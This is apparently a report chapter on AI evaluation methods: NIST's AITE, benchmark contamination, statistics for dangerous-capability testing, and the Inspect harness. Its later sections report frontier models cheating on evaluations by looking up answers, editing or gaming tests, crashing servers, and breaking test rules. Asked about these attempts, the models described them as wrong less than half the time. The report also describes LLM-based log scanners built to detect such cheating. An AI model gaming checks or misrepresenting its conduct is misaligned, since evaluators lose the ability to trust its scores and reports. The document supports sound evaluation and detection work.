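In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways for outsiders to take part. A data provider supplies an original dataset that nobody else can get and a meaningful task to perform on it. For example, a hospital might supply unpublished scans and ask models to find fractures. In return, the data provider learns how leading models perform on its own problem without having to build a testing system. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data under the same scoring rules. NIST sequesters the data, so developers cannot see it or train on it. Participation is voluntary,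 and NIST handles both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not classified.

AITE began with three tasks, all of which combine an image with written instructions. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their sizes and scoring rules:

- Quantum science (641 trials). Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and experts adjust them largely by trial and error. The model looks at a measurement and estimates the probability of each of three states. NIST scores the squared error of its estimates.
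- Genomics (10,000 trials). The model examines an image of genome data to help identify variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. The score combines its rate of misses with its rate of false alarms, giving them equal weight.
- Public safety (3,000 trials). The model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show evidence of a public safety event. The score again combines misses and false alarms but weights them differently.

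At launch, NIST had results for only one model, an openly available one from autumn 2025 that it calls Example Model 1. NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports an average error rate of 0.561 in genomics, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for the limited number of trials) of 0.549 to 0.572. If this is a plain average of the two error rates, as the name suggests, the model did slightly worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5. Its public safety score was 0.069, where lower is better, with an interval of 0.031 to 0.104. The top of that interval is more than three times the bottom, so another model would need a clearly lower score to be considered better.

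A leaderboard must include more than one model to help a buyer choose. NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, starting with a very limited number of new tests and models and eventually covering hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. The timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. For each result, the public leaderboard will show the dataset, task, model, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty.

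AITE does not give grades or set a pass mark. NIST warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that results on the evaluation's few tasks may not resemble results on new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. An emergency service would have to decide whether 0.069 was good enough, probably after testing the model on its own cameras.

None of the three tasks concerns a dangerous capability, but dangerous-capability testers might find the arrangement for handling data useful. A biosecurity laboratory may have questions that it cannot safely publish or send to an AI company. It could give them to a government tester that already knows how to store them, run models on them and report the scores. The tester would have to keep the results off the public leaderboard, as it would in classified testing, so that attackers could not see which model to use.

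### Why the questions are secret

SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, was for a time the standard test of AI coding. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. In each task, a model has to fix a reported problem in the code, and automatic tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable, human-checked subset of the older SWE-bench. It was also meant for both standardised benchmarking and dangerous-capability testing. Developers quoted their scores when they launched products, and OpenAI used such tasks to track whether models could act on their own, a risk covered by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

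In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It found that models had learned from some of the tasks and solutions during training, which it compared to giving students the exam questions and answers beforehand. It also audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

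These percentages amount to about 82 of the 500 tasks. If none of those tasks accepted a correct solution, a model that hadn't memorised the expected answers could score at most about 84%. The leading models were already close to that limit, so further gains might have come from memorised answers rather than better programming.

Contamination mainly misleads buyers. The faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is, so they matter more to people checking for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

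Secret questions protect well against contamination, because a model cannot learn answers that its developer has never had. They don't fix faulty tests, though, and may make the faults harder to find. Anyone could inspect the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but a developer that scores poorly on AILuminate's official set cannot look for mistakes in it and has to trust MLCommons to check the prompts and the grader.

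It is also hard to keep the test questions secret, because many chatbots run only on their developer's computers and a tester has to send the questions there. AILuminate's team listed this among the ways its benchmark could fail. One remedy on the list is to have the developer's engineers confirm that they will not record the questions. The list grew out of problems the team had found in an earlier version of the benchmark and feared would give people a false sense of safety. It later became the basis of *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), a general catalogue of ways that benchmarks mislead their users.

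### Training to the test

Critics of fixed benchmarks say that developers will improve the score instead of the product. Hiding the questions stops a developer from memorising answers, but it can still train for the kind of question it expects. AILuminate is vulnerable to this because its practice and official prompts come from the same pool. A developer could train Heron to refuse anything that resembles the practice prompts, and Heron would probably also do well on the official ones, but it might still answer a dangerous request written in a different style. The benchmark also doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused every request would earn the top grade.

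insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that AILuminate's organisers stressed at launch that the tested models had no prior exposure to the prompts and no access to the grader. That is a good answer to concerns about tuning models to the test in the first round of results, but developers have since had time to study the practice set.

For later rounds, MLCommons relies on rules. A developer may not use techniques that raise the score without making the product correspondingly safer, such as tuning a model to refuse questions on topics in the hazard categories. It must sell the system it submitted, with the same safeguards. If it quotes a result from a retired version, it must say the result is obsolete. MLCommons can correct the record publicly or ban a system permanently.

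The rule on tuning will be hard to enforce. Every developer trains its models to refuse requests for weapons, and an outsider would struggle to tell ordinary safety training from training aimed at the benchmark. MLCommons relies partly on developers' declarations. The practice prompts in version 1.0 also lacked canary strings, distinctive text that could later reveal whether a model had trained on the prompts. The planned assurance programme may add to the problem because it offers practice tests specifically to help developers tune their models before the official test.

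A better reply for a safety benchmark is that some training to the test is desirable. If Heron learns from practice prompts to refuse weapons requests, and then refuses similar requests from real users, the benchmark has done some good. MLCommons could check whether the training carries over by testing Heron with prompts from a new supplier that had never seen the old ones. If the share of violating answers rose sharply, Heron had mostly learned to pass the test. The reserve prompts can reveal memorisation, but they are less likely to reveal this problem because they were written to the same brief as the practice prompts.

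NIST has a stronger defence in theory. A developer could train for one genomics task, but with hundreds of tasks from different data providers, it would be easier to build a better model than to train for each task. AITE has only three tests so far. Until it has many more, a developer could tune a model to the hidden data without seeing a question, by submitting many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk, with little downside for NIST while AITE is so small.

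## Official benchmark guidance and its statistics

NIST reports its AITE scores with a margin of error, but many benchmark scores come without one. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, writes that audits of widely used benchmarks for AI agents often find missing statistical tests, as well as contamination and faulty scoring. NIST and its foreign counterparts have been writing guidance that could help with these problems. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft set of practices for running benchmarks, and an international guide builds on it. NIST AI 800-3 covers what a score measures and how uncertain it is. Much of the guidance concerns average performance, which is what a buyer usually needs to know, but a security official who relied on averages could badly underestimate what a model can do.

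### What the guidance covers

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. It covers, in order, choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The international guide still cited the draft in July, and NIST's *Search Publications* list, which has entries up to June 2026, includes AI 800-3 but no final AI 800-2.

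The guide comes from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the EU, including NIST's CAISI and UK AISI. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices in February. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the list reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the AI 800-2 draft. The July guide is the network's first on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

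The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that software grades, often with another language model. It does not cover how to build a test or how to interpret the results. It also leaves out:

- red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards
- tests of agents, which raise further questions about scaffolds (the code that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and sandboxes
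- expert assessment of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which NIST covers in a separate draft, SP 2400-801.

Dangerous-capability testers rely on most of these. The guide would cover a test in which Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, answered 500 multiple-choice questions about viruses, but not a test in which Heron broke into a server or a trial in which novices used it in a laboratory. The Network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably run them first. It notes that many of the same practices apply to agents and recommends combining automated tests with other kinds. It also warns that evaluators who automate their grading may drift towards testing whatever a machine can easily score.

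The guide's advice on comparability is useful for both purposes because it separates how testers score a model's outputs from how they obtain them. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal. Suppose Heron works best with a short instruction and a rival model with a long worked example. An insurer that plans to use one standard prompt should test both models with that prompt. A security official should give each model the prompt that suits it, but use the same rule to decide whether each has broken into the server. The official can then compare the two models at their best, provided the testers put similar effort into each.

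Much of the remaining advice suits either kind of test. Evaluators should keep full logs, check automatic graders against human judgements, and tune their prompts on different items from those that produce the final score. They should also check that their copy of the model is sound, because the company running it may have weakened it by compressing it to save computing power or by configuring it badly. An official who tested a weakened copy might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

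### Accuracy on these questions, and on others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate of each may be the same number, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different set of questions could have been easier or harder.

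Suppose a benchmark has 100 coding tasks. Heron always solves 60 of them, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. If it tries every task once, its expected score is 60 + 10, or 70%.

For these 100 tasks, chance affects only the 20 that Heron solves half the time. If *p* is the success rate on a task, one attempt has a variance (a measure of random spread) of *p*(1 − *p*). This variance is 0.25 for each of those 20 tasks and zero for the rest. The variance of the whole score is 20 × 0.25 / 100², or 0.0005. Its square root is the standard error (the typical size of the chance error), which is 2.2 percentage points.

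To generalise to the wider population of tasks, the evaluator must also account for which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. A single attempt at a task drawn at random from that population has a 70% chance of success, so the variance of the score is 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or 0.0021, and the standard error is 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 66% to 74% for the benchmark's tasks and from 61% to 79% for the population.

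One attempt per task is not enough to calculate the smaller error, because the evaluator sees about 70 successes and 30 failures and cannot tell which successes were lucky. Repeated attempts reveal which were lucky, but they do little to reduce the uncertainty about other tasks. If Heron tries each task ten times, the standard error falls to 0.7 points for these tasks but only to 4.1 for the population. An evaluator who can run 1,000 attempts would do better to use 1,000 different tasks once each, which reduces the population error to 1.4 points.

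The distinction can affect a purchase. Suppose a rival always solves eight of the 20 tasks that Heron never solves, and otherwise performs the same. If both models score as expected, the rival is eight points ahead. The standard error of that difference is 3.2 points for these 100 tasks, so the rival is very probably better at them. For the population of tasks, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the 95% interval for the rival's lead just includes zero. The insurer wants to know how the models would perform on its own code, which isn't in the benchmark, so it needs the larger, population standard error.

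### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also show how to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. Statisticians in other fields have long used such models, but few AI evaluators do. The model treats a right answer as the result of how capable the AI system is and how hard the question is. A common form is:

ln(*pᵢⱼ* / (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)) = *α* + *βᵢ* + *uⱼ*,  with *uⱼ* ~ N(0, *σ*²)

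Here *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that AI system *i* answers question *j* correctly. The left side is the log-odds, which puts that probability on a scale from minus infinity to plus infinity. *α* is a baseline, *βᵢ* is how much better or worse system *i* is than the baseline, and *uⱼ* is how easy question *j* is. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed value *βᵢ* for each system but treats the *uⱼ* values as random draws from a bell curve with spread *σ*.

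If Heron's *α* + *βᵢ* is 0.85, it has a 70% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. On a hard question with *uⱼ* = −2, its log-odds are −1.15 and its chance is 24%. On an easy one with *uⱼ* = 2, its chance is 95%. The evaluator averages these chances over the whole bell curve to get generalized accuracy. With a spread of 2, the average is about 63%, lower than Heron's chance on the average question, because hard questions reduce its chance by more than easy ones raise it.

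*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses this kind of model to compare six versions of Google's Gemini on 428 questions, and lets difficulty vary between questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies it to safety benchmarks, where the researchers gave systems the same prompts several times under different conditions, such as with and without web search. The technique can therefore work on safety data as well as ordinary scores.

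However, it depends on the bell curve. The 100 coding tasks above would fit one poorly, because Heron always solves most of them and never solves another 20. An evaluator can check for a poor fit by plotting the estimated difficulties. The hardest tasks often matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, but successes on them are rare and the estimate there depends most on the assumed curve.

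### Results for 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried these methods on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows the GPQA-Diamond results for some of the models. The methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different margins of error.

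The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. It made the margins for benchmark accuracy much too wide, as it would for Heron (4.6 points instead of 2.2). For generalized accuracy, its margins were valid, but repeated trials narrowed them and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy.

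The mixed model also showed that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 AI models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be difficult for people and for models, or that the labels were wrong. A tester who left out an attack step because an expert thought it too hard for a model might therefore miss a real ability.

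NIST also compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One consisted of word problems about simple tables, and the other required judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models tended to get the same table problems right or wrong each time, but they were less consistent from one attempt to the next on the logic problems.

In an extreme example, one model always solves 83 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 17, while another has an 83% chance of solving each task. After two attempts at each task, the first model has still solved 83, and the second has solved about 97. An average over single attempts hides this difference, which matters to anyone who can try again.

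### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose Heron makes 20 attempts to break into a test server and fails every time. The usual formula for a margin of error uses the observed success rate, so it gives 0% plus or minus zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to find the highest true success rate at which 20 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 13.9%, so the test does not rule out a true success rate that high.

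A model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts. The 20 failures are therefore consistent with a model that would nearly always get an attacker in within 20 tries.

The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of straight failures, so it takes 299 to bring the limit down to 1%. Even 1% may be too high. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this overall chance is no more than 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 straight failures, or 58 for every attempt the attacker might make.

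Few testers can do that when each attempt takes an agent several hours, and trials with human volunteers are even more limited. The tester can instead make the task easier than a real attack. If Heron can't break into the server even with the right tools and a hint about the flaw, 20 failures are much stronger evidence than 20 failures without that help would be. The tester can also record how far each attempt got, since a model that always fails at the last step is more worrying than one that fails at the first. All these calculations account only for chance, not for weak elicitation.

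Comparisons between models lead to a similar mistake. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a mixed model to compare language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It found no strong evidence that four of them differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A buyer choosing among them therefore has good reason to consider the cheapest. But a developer might make the same argument to a security official, that its new model is not significantly better at hacking than an older one that proved safe. If the old model solved 2 of 20 tasks and the new one solved 5, the difference would not be statistically significant, but the new model's true success rate could still be up to about 38 percentage points higher.

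A developer makes a similar claim when it uses the EU Code of Practice's exemption for "similarly safe" models. Statisticians would support it with an equivalence test. The developer would first decide how much extra capability is acceptable, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit.

### Several attempts and several routes

The Network points out that how evaluators combine several attempts at an item changes what they measure. Suppose Heron makes five attempts at a task and has a 40% chance of solving it on each attempt. Its average success rate is 40%, but its chance of succeeding in most of the attempts is 32%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 92%.

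The last of these measures is called pass@*k*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits an attacker who can keep trying. The usual way to estimate it is to make *n* attempts, count the successes *c*, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts includes a success:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If Heron succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ gives 67%. This shortcut underestimates the true value on average. Neither method solves the problem of zero successes, since both then give 0%.

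Evaluators also have to calculate pass@*k* for each task before averaging. Heron averages 70% on the 100 coding tasks with one attempt each. With five attempts, it solves 79% of them, because there are 20 it never solves, but putting the 70% average into the shortcut gives 99.8%. The average can therefore exaggerate the benefit of repeated attempts as well as conceal it.

A 1% success rate is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that Heron has a 1% chance of breaking into any hospital's network, or that it always breaks into one hospital in 100 and never into the others. In the second case, an attacker who wants one particular hospital probably gains nothing from repeated attempts, but a criminal who would take a ransom from any of them can try all 100 and is certain to find the weak one.

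Attackers can also choose their method. Suppose there are five ways into a network, and Heron succeeds 60% of the time with one of them and never with the rest. A rival model succeeds 12% of the time with each. Both average 12%, but an attacker who knows the best method has a 60% chance with Heron and 12% with the rival. When any one method will do, the official should look at the highest rate. When an attack has several steps that must all succeed, and the steps are independent, the official should multiply their rates. Five steps at 90% each give an overall chance of 59%. A model that always succeeds at four steps and never at the fifth averages 80%, but it cannot complete the attack unless the attacker can do the fifth step without it.

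The highest observed success rate is partly due to luck. Suppose Heron has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt with any of 50 methods, and the testers try each method ten times. There is a 99% chance that at least one method will succeed at least twice, and so appear to work at least 20% of the time. The testers should then repeat the best-looking method and use only the new attempts to estimate its success rate.

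### Reliability

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers asked NIST to give reliability a larger place in its guidance. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way each time
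- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and faults in its tools
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how bad its failures are.

Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of the first three improved only slightly. The agents often coped well with technical faults yet failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently.

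A buyer has good reason to want these figures. If an agent always fails on the same kind of claim, an insurer can send those claims to a person, but it can't do that if the failures are unpredictable. The Princeton researchers add that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that a person supervises but too low for one that works alone.

A model's unreliability should not reassure a security official much if an attacker can easily retry. Reliability matters more when failures waste a lot of time or money, or are hard to notice. For example, a novice following a model's laboratory advice may lose weeks to one wrong step and never learn which step it was. A model that accurately flags its likely errors could help that novice a great deal, so predictability might be worth measuring in both kinds of test.

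The comment also recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, not only the average. It notes that the AI 800-2 draft already allows high-stakes risk assessments to focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. The best and worst cases can be the same event, since the best result for an attacker is the worst for the public. The Network likewise suggests using average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk.

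### Where to set the alarm

An official with the right measure still has to decide which test results should lead to restrictions on a model. Suppose dangerous models succeed in 20% of attempts at a critical task and harmless ones in 5%, and the official tests each model 20 times. The table shows what would happen under four possible rules with 100 models of each kind. The last two columns count each false alarm as one unit of harm.

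| Restrict a model after | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Total harm if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | Total harm if a miss is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success or more | 1 | 64 | 65 | 87 |
| 2 or more | 7 | 26 | 33 | 165 |
| 3 or more | 21 | 8 | 28 | 420 |
| 4 or more | 41 | 2 | 43 | 824 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the best rule is to restrict a model after three successes. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the official should restrict it after one. A standard 5% significance test would be a poor choice because it limits falsealarms but not misses. With these figures, it would require four successes before restricting a model and would miss 41 of the 100 dangerous models.

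With so few attempts per model, even the best rule only reduces harm to 87 units, compared with 100 if the official restricted all 200 models without testing any. With 100 attempts per model and a threshold of ten successes, the official would miss fewer than one dangerous model in 100 and restrict about three harmless ones, for a total harm of about 7. More testing would therefore reduce harm much more than a better threshold would. The real figures would be far less certain, since nobody knows in advance how often a dangerous model succeeds.

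### Which methods carry over

| Method in ordinary benchmarking | Does it carry over? | Use in a dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The same scoring rule for every model, checked against human graders | Unchanged | A faulty grader misleads both kinds of tester |
| Repeated trials, full logs and stated uncertainty | Unchanged | More trials may be necessary because successes can be rare |
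| Mixed models | With a different target | Estimate the success rate on each critical task |
| Average over attempts | With a different target | Use pass@*k*, with *k* taken from the threat model |
| Average over tasks | With a different target | Use the easiest route, or the chance of completing every step |
| Two-sided confidence interval | With a different target | Use the upper limit on what the model might do |
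| The same prompts and settings for every model | No | Give each model what brings out its ability |
| "No significant difference" as a reason for approval | No | Require an equivalence test with a limit set in advance |
| Generalizing from a random sample of tasks | Usually no | Attackers do not choose tasks at random |

Generalized accuracy assumes that a benchmark represents a larger population of tasks. An insurer can roughly meet this condition by drawing 200 bugs at random from its own repair records. No comparable list of attacks exists, and testers tend to choose tasks they can build safely in a sandbox and score automatically. A generalized accuracy of 12% on hacking tasks, with a margin of error of three percentage points, would look precise but might not describe any real attacker's chances of success.

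Benchmark accuracy supports a smaller claim that the official can still use, about how often Heron broke into these particular servers with these particular tools. The official then has to show from the threat model that real targets have the same weaknesses, which requires evidence about attackers and their targets that benchmark scores don't contain.

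## Inspect: one testing harness for both purposes

The methods in the previous section depend on repeated trials, known settings and full logs, all of which the harness provides. Benchmark testers and dangerous-capability testers both use a harness called Inspect. UK AISI built it to test frontier models and released it as open-source software in May 2024. In its announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the government offered Inspect to start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments for testing anything from a model's core knowledge to its ability to act on its own.

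### The parts of a test

UK AISI's *Inspect*, the harness's documentation, describes three parts that every test combines:

- The dataset is a list of tasks. Each has an input, which is the prompt, and a target, which is the right answer or some guidance for the grader.
- The solver gets an answer out of the model. It may send the prompt once, or it may run an agent that uses tools over many turns, in which case it includes the scaffold.
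- The scorer compares the answer with the target. It may match text, ask a language model to grade the answer, or run the tester's own code.

A model interface connects these parts to more than 20 providers, so a tester can switch models by changing one name. The log records the settings, every message and tool call, and the score.

Inspect's documentation opens with two examples. In SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the solver sends each question once and a language model grades the reply. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver is an agent that types commands in a sandbox, and the scorer looks for the hidden text in its answer. The first is a typical standardised benchmark and the second is typical of cyber risk testing, but each takes only about 20 lines of code and both use the same model interface and log.

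When Inspect uses a language model for grading, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another grader. This default could distort a buyer's comparison of four models, because each would have a different grader and the most lenient might get the highest score.

### One task, run two ways

Suppose a firm that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses wants to rank four models, including Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections. A security official wants to know the most Heron could do for an attacker. Both can use the same 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

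In one task, the input is an instruction to find a hidden string, the flag, on a server. Inspect creates a sandbox, copies the task's files into it and sends Heron the prompt with a list of tools. Heron replies with a command that lists the server's files. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and sends the output back to Heron, which chooses its next command. This continues until Heron submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, messages, cost or tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the flag.

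UK AISI's *Tasks* shows how to run a test like this with two solvers. The default is a simple loop that gives the model tools and no further help. The alternative is an agent that may submit three answers, or five if the tester changes one setting. The firm would use one solver for all four models, while the official would try several and keep the one with which Heron performed best.

| Part | The firm's run | The official's run |
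|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 40 tasks | The same 40 tasks |
| Sandbox | One design for every model | The same design |
| Solver | One for every model | The best one found for each model |
| Model settings and limits | The same for every model | Tuned to each model, with a larger budget |
| Scorer | Does the answer contain the flag? | The same rule |
| Log | Full record | Full record in the same format |

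If Heron solves 12 tasks in the firm's run and 19 in the official's, then apart from chance, the difference comes from the solver and settings. Inspect makes it easy to keep the other parts fixed. A tester can change the solver, model and limits from the command line, but UK AISI's *Task Configuration* says that changing the dataset or scorer requires writing code. A new solver replaces the old one completely, but setup steps the task's author marked as essential still run.

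Some solver settings change what a score means. Allowing five answers hardly helps a model guess a long random flag, but it would guarantee success on a multiple-choice question with four options. The number of answers allowed should therefore appear beside the score.

Inspect also helps testers compare results over time. They can export the settings from an old log and run them again, or apply a new scorer to old answers without paying to run the model again. For the ready-made tests, UK AISI's *Task Versioning* describes a version number that goes up when a change may make new results incomparable with old ones.

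### Who uses Inspect

Several risk-testing organisations have adopted Inspect. CAISI runs its evaluations on it. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can work on their own, has built a cloud testing platform on top of it. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) quotes METR calling Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, as it explained in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

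Inspect is now also used for ordinary benchmarking. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests, including many of coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lets dataset publishers attach instructions for running their datasets in Inspect.

Risk testers also use general software tools and public benchmarks. Inspect's sandboxes can run on Docker and Kubernetes, which software companies use to package and run their products, and CAISI has run the public coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On the *Inspect Evals* page of Manifund, a charitable funding site, the collection's maintainers write that UK AISI, CAISI and METR all use the collection, and that one use is to measure how much a better scaffold improves a model's results.

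It is less clear whether risk testers use software made specifically for commercial testing. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists add-ons that connect Inspect to Weights and Biases, a commercial experiment-tracking service, and others that let testers use the coding products Claude Code and Codex CLI as solvers. Another add-on, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Harbor*, runs tasks written for Harbor, the official harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Risk testers could use any of these add-ons, but their existence doesn't show that any risk testers have.

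### Right answers by unintended routes

A score shows whether the model got the right answer, but someone has to read the log to find out how. In 2025 CAISI searched logs from its past evaluations for models that had cheated. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how testers implemented it. A model might find information that gives away the solution, or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task.

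| Benchmark | Tasks | What some models did | Share of logs (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | 15 | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

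Cybench takes its 40 tasks from hacking competitions for people, and many of the solutions are online. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by looking up the answer, one for the older o3, and none for any other model. The number of runs varied between models, so these counts can't be compared as rates. If a model tried each task once, three such cases would add 7.5 percentage points to its score. Such cases can therefore be rare across all logs but still have a large effect on one model's score.

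Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model in the Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests that would judge their code on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't affect their scores because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

CAISI was partly to blame for the problem. It had not told models not to look up Cybench solutions. Unlike other testers, it had also given models internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and it learned of the difference only by reading logs that the others had published. CAISI announced in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it would run coding tests offline and limit internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It also rewrote its prompts to state the rules more clearly.

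UK AISI reported in July 2026, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that the problem persists in newer models. Every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. More capable models did not consistently try this more or less often, which UK AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as capability. UK AISI counted attempts, whereas CAISI's percentages count successes, so the results are not directly comparable.

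These attempts don't necessarily affect published scores. UK AISI's staff read the logs before releasing results and know of no successful cheating in the results they have reported. But the checks take time, and UK AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the model can't replace reading the log, because when UK AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts either.

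### The effect on a ranking and on a risk estimate

Suppose Heron solves 12 of the 40 tasks as intended and looks up the answers to three more, while a rival solves 14 as intended. Heron wins by 15 to 14, so the firm ranks the wrong model first. Models differ in how often they try shortcuts and how often they succeed, so cheating doesn't raise every score equally. The firm can correct its ranking by counting tasks solved by cheating as failures for every model. CAISI recommends this where the prompt has stated the rules.

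The official has a harder problem, because counting the three tasks as successes may exaggerate Heron's hacking skill and cause a false alarm, while counting them as failures may hide a real ability. Heron might have solved them properly if it hadn't found the answers first. The official knows only that Heron can solve between 12 and 15 of the tasks, and should rerun the three with the loophole closed.

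The official must also decide whether the shortcut would help a real attacker. Looking up the solution to a competition puzzle doesn't help against a company whose weaknesses nobody has written about. But criminals often exploit published flaws, so a model that can find and use the right one could be dangerous. A model that crashes a server by overloading it has succeeded if the threat model covers disruption, but it may provide little uplift because attackers can already do this without AI.

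Refusals distort scores in the other direction. In an earlier study, UK AISI analysed 6,390 logs from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 private cyber tasks ten times each. One model did almost nothing except refuse in about 30% of its attempts, and the harness scored these as failures. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

If Heron refuses in 30 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 35 of the other 70, its score is 35%. This score is useful to the firm if the product it buys will refuse just as often. For the official, the score is a minimum, because Heron succeeds in half of the attempts it doesn't refuse. If the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, an attacker who overcame the refusals could expect to succeed about 50% of the time.

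### Reviewing logs with AI

CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it used Inspect to build the review tool described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several language models each receive a log, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of ways to cheat with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model reports any cheating it finds, cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI averages these ratings and counts a case if the average is at least 5. People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but the tool may have missed others.

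CAISI contributed what it had learned to a joint paper with UK AISI and other testers. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend that testers:

1. decide what the review is for
2. organise the logs in a database
3. read some of them, including both successes and failures
4. turn the general question into specific signs to look for
5. build a scanner, which is an automatic check that may search for keywords or ask a language model
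6. compare the scanner's labels with human ones
7. use the results to fix the test or analyse the model's behaviour.

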